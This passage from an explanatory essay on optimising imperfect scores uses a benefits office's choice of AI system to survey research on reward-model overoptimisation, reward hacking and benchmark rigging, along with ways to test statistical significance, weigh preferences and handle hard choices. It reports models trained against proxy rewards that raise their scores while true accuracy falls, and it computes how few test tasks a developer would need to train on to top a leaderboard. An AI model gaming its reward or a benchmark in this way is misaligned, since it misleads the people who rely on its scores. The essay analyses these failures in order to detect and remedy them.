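where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 2.25 and c = 0, the fraction is the 64% from the office's test. The goal keeps rising with the score as long as it varies more than the error does. Yet among the very top scorers, the correlation between score and goal falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, and it shows that a vanishing correlation at the top of a leaderboard doesn't prove that optimisation has become harmful.

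In the harmful example, the error has a long tail and tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. The highest scores then come almost entirely from huge errors, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum. A marking scheme that is slightly wrong about every answer may therefore be safer for the office than one that is nearly always right but gives top marks to a few disastrous answers.

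### When the score leaves out an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a person cares about several attributes but gives a machine a score that covers only some of them. It assumes that more of every attribute is better, that increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and that each attribute has a lowest possible level. The machine keeps changing the world until it can raise its score no further, and the score is the person's only control over how it does this.

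In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources cap the sum of their squares at 100. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the score counts only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure. The system starts with little revenue and a lot of diversity and well-being.

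| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

Trading diversity for revenue helps at first, because the designers have plenty of diversity and hardly any revenue. After the midpoint, each gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity lost, but the score keeps rising. The system ends with a total of 14.1, lower than it started.

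Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could still raise the score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the score, so the process would not yet have settled.

That result may be harmless if the minimum isn't very bad. The second theorem covers cases where it is. For any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps going in one direction eventually reaches a state that is infeasible or worse than that level. The condition holds, for instance, if each attribute matters less and less relative to the resources it uses as it grows, with some further technical requirements. Under this condition, the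 final utility can be arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without it, that conclusion fails for some scores.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a smaller example that shows the role of the lower limit. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the score counts only x. The highest possible utility is 6.64.

| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final total |
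|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The extra x gained by sacrificing y is tiny, but the machine takes it anyway because y costs it nothing.

### When the damage is limited

The theorem doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off than before. In Neth's example with a lower limit of zero, someone who starts at x = 3 and y = 3 sees their utility fall from 6 to 4.25, but someone who starts at 2 and 2 sees it rise from 4 to 4.25. Leaving an attribute out of the score can also be harmless. If utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the score counts only y, the machine puts everything into y, which also maximizes utility.

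Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although optimisation can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, is easier to check. It requires that some attribute omitted from the score is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both conditions hold, optimising the score will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The office could ask whether a system that leaked every claimant's file would be worse than its present system, however good its answers were. If so, it shouldn't let vendors compete on a score that leaves out privacy. But the result doesn't show how soon the harm would begin.

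Optimizing a score can lead to a bad outcome even when the score includes every attribute people care about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider scores that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. Optimizing such a score always leads to the efficient set, because the score can still be raised from any other state. They prove that, for every point in the efficient set, optimizing some score of this kind leads to that point. The worst outcome such a score can produce is therefore the worst point in the efficient set.

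In the four-attribute example, that point has a revenue of 10 and zero on the other three attributes, for a total of 10. A score that omitted two attributes and weighted the other two equally led to a total of 14.1, so a score that includes all four can lead to a worse result than one that leaves some out. The size of the error matters a lot. A weighted sum that counts revenue double leads to a total of 18.9, only 1.1 below the best, while one that counts revenue ten times leads to 12.8.

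The total can't fall below 10 here, so a catastrophic result, with all four attributes at zero, is impossible. Likewise, if the office scores A, B and C on all four attributes but chooses the weights badly, the worst it can do is buy A. This guarantee no longer holds once vendors start adding new systems.

Cross and colleagues also ask whether checking a score against people's judgements could rule out disaster. They imagine a computer controlling two railway switches, which gives four possible outcomes. Its values match people's on three of them, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. The computer would therefore choose the crash, despite agreeing with people on 75% of outcomes. They prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, misjudging a single outcome is enough to cause a catastrophe, however many outcomes there are. More outcomes must be misjudged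 if people would be fully satisfied with many of them. For example, if 10 outcomes out of 100 are perfect and the others vary in value, a catastrophic score has to misjudge at least 11.

These theorems prove that harmful scores exist, but not that developers are likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe one of the scores they construct as unnatural. Estimating the likelihood would require knowing which mistakes training tends to produce.

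### Experiments on overoptimisation

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring overoptimisation in this setting is hard because people would have to judge a great many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

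They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which tells how far the optimised model's answers depart from the original model's. The gold score, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

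reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they fade. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also point out that bell-shaped noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it would only make the gains smaller than they looked.

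Recent experiments show the same pattern with newer kinds of score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and checked them on a different set of questions. In a medical test, the score on this check (the gold score) peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training. By step 600 it had fallen, while the score used in training (the proxy) had risen to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

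*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more severe failure in a model trained to answer legal questions. Training made its answers 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. On 320 held-out questions, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller held-out set fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose.

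Optimising an imperfect score does harm when the score's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a score that is always exactly 10 points too high does no harm, because it still ranks every answer correctly. The paper also describes how a changed prompt raised a system's "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, without making the system any more precise at identifying defects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) adds that a score needs to be accurate mainly among the best answers, because an optimiser chooses between those. A score can agree with people on most ordinary answers and still be wrong about the best ones.

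The amount of data behind a score limits how far it is worth optimising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality is no more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm from 8.7 to 13.3 and the ceiling by only 24%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The gold model is still a stand-in for people, so the fit supports the shape of the law more than any particular stopping point for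 a real product.

### How hard a ranking is to rig

A developer can also raise a benchmark score by training on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a given model on to put it first. The paper assumes that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it and changes nothing else.

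If a leaderboard ranks models by average score, a developer should start with the tasks on which its model does worst. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 2 points over 57 tasks, or 114 points in total. If the model scores 40% on two of the tasks, perfect scores on those two would add 120 points and put it in first place.

A mean win rate is harder to rig. It is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. A model that already beats most others on a task has little to gain there, however many points it adds. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model on two older benchmarks.

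| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority comparisons | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | **44.5 (78%)** | **22 (92%)** |

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because they computed the exact answer for every model in both benchmarks with ordinary optimisation software.

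Models near the top are more of a worry than the median model, because they need far less help to come first and would attract less suspicion if they did. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough to put 14% of the models first under the average and 5% under the mean win rate. There are only 22 models, so these percentages represent three models and one model respectively.

The assumptions favour the cheat, because leaked questions may raise a score only partly and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks. The mean win rate also has a drawback: adding a model can change the order of the others, which violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. The HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to average scores in 2025 partly for this reason. A buyer who runs private tests can keep the average and guard the questions, but a public leaderboard has more reason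 to accept the mean win rate's drawback.

### Weights for developers who respond

Benchmarks can also steer honest effort. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask which weights a benchmark should publish if a lab will direct its work towards them. Their answer is

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | What a point on each test item is worth to society |
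| v | The weight the benchmark gives each item (v* is the best choice) |
| M | How much the lab's response to a weight on one item raises the scores on all items |
| Σ | The random variation in the scores, such as luck in training |
| r | How much the lab dislikes risk |

To derive it, let a be the lab's effort on activities such as collecting data or running reinforcement learning. The scores are y = Aa + ε, where A describes how effort raises scores and ε is random noise with variance Σ. Effort costs ½aᵀCa, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The lab benefits from its weighted score, vᵀy, and dislikes variation in it. It therefore maximises

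vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − ½r vᵀΣv

An extra unit of effort stops being worthwhile when Aᵀv = Ca, so the lab chooses a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. Its expected scores are then AC⁻¹Aᵀv. Writing M for AC⁻¹Aᵀ, the scores are Mv and the effort costs ½vᵀMv. The benchmark's designer wants the value to society minus the lab's costs, including the burden of risk:

W = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r vᵀΣv

Setting the slope to zero gives Mw = (M + rΣ)v, and solving for v gives the formula.

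With a single item, where M is x and Σ is s, the best weight is w × x/(x + rs). The benchmark should publish a weight further below the true value, w, when the item is noisier, the lab is more cautious or progress is harder. If the lab didn't mind risk or the scores had no noise, the best weights would equal the true values. So in this model, the lab's response to the weights is not enough reason to change them from the true values.

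Suppose avoiding severe errors is worth 3 and answering routine questions is worth 1. Both are equally easy to improve (x = 1) and r is 1, but the noise is 2 for severe errors, which are rare, and 0.25 for routine questions. The best weights are 3/3 = 1 for severe errors and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for routine questions. Using the true values of 3 and 1 as the published weights would produce more improvement, but the lab's score would depend so much more on luck that W would fall from 1.9 to −4.1.

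Spillovers can move the weights further. If the noise stays the same, but routine questions have no value in themselves and work on either item also improves the other by half as much, the formula gives both items a weight of 0.86. Routine questions get this weight because they are a more reliable sign of work that also prevents severe errors.

The opposite can happen when improving one item makes another worse. Suppose the benchmark can't measure severe errors, routine questions are again worth 1, and each point gained on them lowers performance on severe errors by half a point. The gain of 1 comes with a loss of 1.5, so the designer should give routine questions no positive weight. B's vendor faced this kind of incentive when the office rewarded right answers and ignored wrong ones.

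These results depend on counting the lab's costs and risks as losses to society. That is reasonable if the lab passes them on in its prices, but a designer who cared only about claimants would choose larger weights. The model also assumes that the lab can raise its score only by really improving, so it doesn't cover cheating.

Haupt and colleagues examined value, cost and noise separately in OLMES, a collection of older benchmarks, but did not calculate a full set of weights. For value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items had at least one general-knowledge item ranked above it on both counts. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, so a plain average may draw effort towards it. After adjusting for difficulty,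 HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, was about three times as noisy as MMLU. The estimates of cost and noise come from models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far smaller than current commercial models, and the survey covers only workers' wishes.

### Remedies

Held-out measures are the best-supported way to detect overoptimisation. In the legal and medical experiments, the proxy scores looked good throughout, and only a separate test showed the decline. That test has to measure the goal itself. A fresh set of questions would catch a vendor who had memorised the old ones, but the retuned B would score 92% on the new ones too. The office should keep questions that vendors never see and use them to estimate the expected loss. About 550 questions per version would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 4% to 8%. If it picks the best of many versions on the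 same questions, it will again favour versions that scored well by luck, so it also needs a final set that it uses only once.

Stopping early also works if someone can tell when to stop. In the medical experiment, stopping at step 240 would have kept the best result. Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep a model close to the original, but Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, the penalty gave no better gold score than stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Divergence is also only a rough guide to danger, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that if the proxy reward has a long tail, there is always some model with a small penalty, an enormous proxy reward and a poor true result.

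Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. If one option in 1,000 is disastrous but has the highest score, a maximiser picks it every time. A quantiliser that draws evenly from the top 10% picks it one time in 100. However, a quantiliser loses some quality whenever the score is right. The paper's case for quantilisers is theoretical.

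Penalties for uncertainty mark down answers whose score is in doubt. Suppose three reward models give one answer 9, 9 and 2, and another 7, 7 and 6. Both average 6.7, but a developer who compares each answer's lowest score will choose the second. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which such methods reduced overoptimisation. These methods can't correct an error that all the models share. If all three models had learned to count right answers and ignore wrong ones, they would all score the retuned B as an improvement.

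The remaining option is to revise the score as the system changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in their model. The person includes the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use, lets the machine run briefly, and then chooses again. In the content example, that means rewarding revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stopping. For this to work, the machine must change things slowly and waste nothing. Neth objects that the person must also measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that someone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better score, which requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse.

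Experiments on revising reward models have had mixed results. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates made the reward model agree with an expert model's judgement again. But when the reward model learned only from numerical scores, the language model overoptimised again within 200 training steps of every update. Overoptimisation was less of a problem when the reward model also learned from the expert's written feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

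The office could revise its score to rank vendors on expected loss, at $20 per wrong answer. Retuning B to answer everything would then count against the vendor. But the $20 is an average over errors of different severity, so it is a proxy too. Suppose the vendor cuts wrong answers from 4% to 3%, but the share of them that permanently cost a claimant money doubles from 5% to 10%, and the share that do no lasting harm falls by the same five percentage points. The expected loss per question would fall from 80 to 60 cents under the score, but the loss calculated from the office's own prices for each level of severity would rise to $1.05. Detecting that change from test questions alone would take about 39,000 questions per version, so the office should also watch appeals and corrected payments after the system goes live.

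## Checking whether the ranking holds

At $20 per wrong answer, B has the lowest expected loss. The office should check whether measurement errors or uncertain prices could put another system first before it signs a contract for B.

### Whether a measured gap is real

Suppose the error rates of A and B each come from 500 separate questions, so A gave 10 wrong answers and B gave 20. The standard error is roughly how far a measured rate tends to fall from the true one. For a rate p measured on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.63 percentage points for A and 0.88 for B. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula for the gap between two independent scores:

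√(0.63² + 0.88²) = 1.08 points

The measured gap of 2 points is about 1.9 standard errors. If the two systems were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points.

Testing both systems on the same questions can narrow the interval without extra testing. Suppose both systems got the same 8 questions wrong, A alone missed another 2 and B alone missed another 12. The office takes the difference between the systems on each question and divides the standard deviation of those differences by √500. The standard error falls to 0.74 points, so the gap is now 2.7 standard errors, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Pairing the results this way would not have helped if the systems had missed none of the same questions.

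*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Asking every question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the prediction noise. In paired comparisons across more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a gap must typically reach 11 points to be significant if the models answer separate questions. The estimate falls to 8 points if they answer the same questions, and to 2 to 4 points if each model's scores are also averaged over repeated answers.

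An office that asks 100 questions five times each still has a sample of 100, not 500, because repeats are not new questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, standard errors that account for repeats can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

If a language model marks the answers, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions add error. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Even the smaller correction would raise the office's standard error from 0.74 points to about 1.6, and the gap between A and B would be only 1.3 standard errors. Adding questions would narrow the interval but not remove the marking model's errors, so the office should try several marking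 models and several wordings of the instructions.

Comparing more systems also makes false alarms more likely. Six models make 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate produce at least one false alarm 54% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that analysts have to account for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. For the three pairs among A, B and C, a gap must then reach 2.4 standard errors. The gap between A and B reaches that threshold in the paired test but not in the unpaired one.

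### Varying the price of error

The office can then vary λ, the price of a wrong answer, from the managers' $8 to the claimants' $60. At each price, a system's regret is its expected loss minus that of the best system.

| System | Expected loss | Regret at $8 | Regret at $60 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.50 + 0.02λ | $0.875 | $0 | $0.875 |
| B | $0.57 + 0.04λ | $0.105 | $0.27 | **$0.27** |
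| C | $0.145 + 0.08λ | $0 | $2.245 | $2.245 |

Checking the two ends of the price range is enough to find a system's highest regret. The gap between any two systems' losses changes linearly with price, and a system's regret is its largest such gap, so regret can dip in the middle of the range but can't exceed the higher of its values at the two ends. B's regret, for example, is zero between the break-even prices of $10.63 and $46.50.

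Under minimax regret, the office chooses the system whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. It doesn't have to say which prices are likely. An office that does have a view can use expected loss instead, which here depends only on the average price. If every price from $8 to $60 is equally likely, the average is $34 and B is best. If there is an 80% chance that the right price is $60 and a 20% chance that it is $8, the average is $49.60. A's expected loss is then $2.49 and B's is $2.55, so A is better on average, although B is still the cautious choice.

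### When people can state only some of their preferences

Managers who can't give weights may still be able to rank the worst-to-best swings by importance. Suppose they put wrong answers first, then referrals, waiting time and cost. Every set of weights that fits this order is a mixture of the four sets in the table.

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong answers | **100** | 66.7 | 0 |
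| Half each on wrong answers and referrals | 50 | **66.7** | 50 |
| A third each on those two and waiting time | 33.3 | **71.5** | 66.7 |
| A quarter on each attribute | 25 | 70.3 | **75** |

A system that won in every row would win under any weights in that order, but none does, so the order alone doesn't determine which system to choose. Some analysts average the four sets of weights, which gives B 68.8 points, A 52.1 and C 47.9. But averaging implies that one wrong answer is as bad as 5.8 referrals, a rate that no manager stated. The order can also mislead if managers rank the attributes by how important they sound and ignore the ranges.

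Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis looks for the weights that would make each option the preferred one, so a group need not state any preferences (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, *SMAA*, 1998). *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) developed the method further. A computer draws many sets of weights and ranks the options under each set. An option's rank is one plus the number of options that score higher (*The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods*, 2013). Its acceptability for first place is the share of weight sets that rank it first.

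The result depends heavily on which weights the computer draws. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) notes that an analyst can draw all weights with equal probability or only those that fit a stated order.

| Ranks first | Any weights | Weights in the managers' order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 13% |
| B | 31% | **86%** |
| C | **65%** | 1% |

C leads in the first column because it is best on three of the four attributes, and when every set of weights is equally likely to be drawn, each attribute gets a quarter of the weight on average. If the office split wrong answers into three kinds, and the systems compared the same way on each, C's share would fall from 65% to 16%. So the 65% mostly reflects how someone drew up the list of attributes, and it is not the probability that C is the right choice.

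The method's other outputs are easier to defend. The central weight vector is the average of the weights that put an option first. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes it as showing what would justify that result. When weights are drawn from all possible weights, A's central weight vector puts 76% on wrong answers and 7% to 8% on each of the other attributes. A manager can judge whether those weights are believable. The confidence factor is the chance that an option comes first under its central weights when the analyst allows for measurement error. If the error rates come from 500 separate questions and everything else is exact, A's confidence factor is about 73%.

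Minimax regret avoids drawing weights, but its result depends on the ends of the price range. If one claimant persuades the office to raise the top price of error from $60 to $100, B's largest regret rises to $1.07 and the rule selects A, however unlikely $100 is. Adding an option can also change the result, even if nobody buys it. Suppose a supplier offers system F, which never gives a wrong answer but refers 30% of questions, charges $0.05 and takes 40 seconds. Its expected loss is $2.05 at any price of error. Over the original range, the largest regrets become $0.875 for A, $0.92 for B and $1.265 for F, so the rule selects A instead of B. The office should therefore settle the range before it calculates, and compare the regrets as well as identify the winner.

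### What another test or question is worth

More information is worth paying for only if it could change the choice. If the managers are sure that a wrong answer costs between $11 and $46, a more exact figure is worth nothing to them, because B is the best choice at every cost in that range.

If every price from $8 to $60 is equally likely, B is the best system 69% of the time. Its regret shrinks from 10.5 cents to zero as the price rises from $8 to $10.63, and grows from zero to 27 cents between $46.50 and $60. Averaged over the whole range, that is

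(½ × 2.625 × $0.105 + ½ × 13.5 × $0.27) / 52 = $0.038

Learning the exact price before choosing would therefore save at most 3.8 cents per question, or about $3,800 over 100,000 questions. Following up with a hundred misinformed claimants would give only a rough estimate of the price, so it is worth less than $3,800.

Zellinger and Thomson handle an uncertain price by averaging the best system's result at each price. That average suits a buyer who will learn the price before choosing. A buyer who has to choose first should average each system's loss separately, because they can't switch systems afterwards. The difference between the two averages is the 3.8 cents.

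The same reasoning shows which measurements to improve. At $20 per error, more testing of A's error rate is pointless if the other figures are right, because A's expected loss would be $1.50 even if it never gave a wrong answer, compared with $1.37 for B. More testing of C could help, because C would beat B if its wrong answers exceeded B's by fewer than 2.1 per 100 questions. The measured difference is 4, with a standard error of 1.5 if each system answered 500 separate questions, so there is about a one in ten chance that C is better. Measuring that difference perfectly would save an average of 1.5 cents per question, or $1,500 over 100,000 questions.

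The office should use its next test questions to compare B and C rather than A and B, even though the gap between B and C is already 2.7 standard errors and the gap between A and B is only 1.9. A significance test shows whether two systems differ, but not whether they differ by enough to affect the choice.

### When people decline to rank two options

Suppose a manager has studied the figures and still won't say whether A or B is better. A misleads fewer claimants, but B leaves fewer of them waiting for staff. A small price cut can test whether the manager considers the two systems equally good. If so, the manager should prefer A once its supplier lowers the charge by one cent. A manager who still declines to rank them did not consider them equally good, so the office would be wrong to record a tie.

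Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a legal career and a musical one, as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

The manager may not know enough. The philosopher Ruth Chang replies that missing facts can't explain every case in which neither option seems better. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang describes someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but the person still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. Nobody else knows better what tastes good to that person. The example is persuasive for taste, but it gives weaker support for stopping an inquiry at the benefits office, where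 a manager may well not know what happens to misinformed claimants.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes that two options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. *Hard Choices* explains parity through the size and direction of the difference between the options. If one option is better, the difference favours it, and if the two are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is not zero but favours neither.

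In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that we don't need a fourth relation. People compare options using rough exchange rates between their good points, and a rough rate can leave it indeterminate which option is better. Suppose the manager's idea of a serious mistake fits any price of error from $30 to $60. The break-even price between A and B is $46.50, which is inside that range. Cutting A's charge by a cent only moves it to $46, so it is still indeterminate which system is better. If A referred 14.5% of questions instead of 20%, the break-even price would fall to $30, and A would be at least as good at every price in the range.

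Some philosophers support the vagueness view with John Broome's "collapsing principle", which holds that if B is definitely not better than A, and it is not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Elson rejects the principle, citing Erik Carlson's case of two philosophers who differ only in rhetorical skill. The less eloquent one is definitely not the better philosopher, but there may be no fact about whether eloquence makes the other one better. Elson instead argues that vague exchange rates exist anyway and explain the puzzling cases, so anyone who adds a new relation has to show why it is needed. *The small improvement argument* (2008) similarly concludes that the argument can't be used to distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

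Chang objects that if the matter were merely indeterminate, people could settle it arbitrarily, which doesn't fit how hard such choices are. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang also argues that no interval of values can represent parity. The office therefore shouldn't describe a price range of $30 to $60 as parity, though the range may represent uncertainty or a vague rate.

| Why the manager declines | What would settle it | What the office can do |
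|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The missing facts | Investigate, if the answer is worth the cost |
| Indifference | Any small improvement | Pick either system, even by coin toss |
| Parity | A large enough improvement | Choose either system and commit to a reason for it |
| Vagueness | A large enough improvement or an agreed rate | Adopt a rate openly, or leave the ranking open |

No survey question can distinguish between the last two rows, but the office can act sensibly without deciding between them. In either case, it shouldn't claim an exact tie or keep commissioning studies in the hope of finding a ranking.

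The office needs to guard against a series of switches that each look harmless. Suppose it replaces A with B, and later goes back to A at a cent more per question than it first paid. The managers wouldn't rank the two systems in either switch, yet the office ends up paying more for the system it started with. Chang thinks that committing to an option gives a person a new reason to stay with it. Broome argues that someone who chooses B over A has also rejected any worse version of A. The office can follow both by recording why it chose B and comparing each new offer with those it has already turned down.

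A program that calculates weighted scores will produce a winner even when the people concerned don't consider any option the best. In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang said that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that AI systems should learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people. The office can flag hard choices in its own spreadsheet by marking any result that changes within the range of prices its managers accept.

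### What to disclose

Some evaluators try to avoid these judgements by publishing every figure separately. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain that this doesn't work because anyone deciding whether a system is good enough has to make such judgements when setting the thresholds. The benefits office can select any of its three remaining systems without setting any weights.

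| Most wrong answers allowed | Most referrals allowed | System that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25% | A |
| 5% | 10% | B |
| 10% | 5% | C |

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examine the EU AI Act, which requires systems it classes as high-risk to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't set a figure. The developer has to list and justify its accuracy metrics, and report the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. The Act doesn't explicitly require separate figures for metrics that the developer has combined. The researchers favour separate figures because a combined score makes it harder for an auditor to see which errors the developer treated as acceptable. They expect technical standards to cover procedure and leave the value judgements to developers, so they want developers to document the reasons for their weights as well as the numbers.

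That advice is sound for buyers too, whether or not the Act covers them. The office's disclosure could be short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attributes and ranges | Wrong answers 2–8%, referrals 2–20%, cost $0.01–0.10, waiting time 3–40 seconds |
| Left out | Whether claimants can trace an answer to a rule; differences between systems in the severity of errors |
| Prices | $20 per wrong answer, $6 per referral, $0.005 per second |
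| Resulting weights | 0.47, 0.42, 0.04 and 0.07, in the order of the attributes above |
| Who set them | The office's managers; claimants put a wrong answer at $60 |
| Measurement | Number of questions, whether the systems shared them, who marked the answers, and the interval for each gap |
| Break-even points | C is best below $10.63 per wrong answer, and A above $46.50 |

The entry on who set the prices matters most when the people who chose them won't be harmed by the errors. A claimant who thinks a wrong answer costs $60 can see from the last row that the office should have bought A, and can challenge the $20 figure without redoing the analysis.
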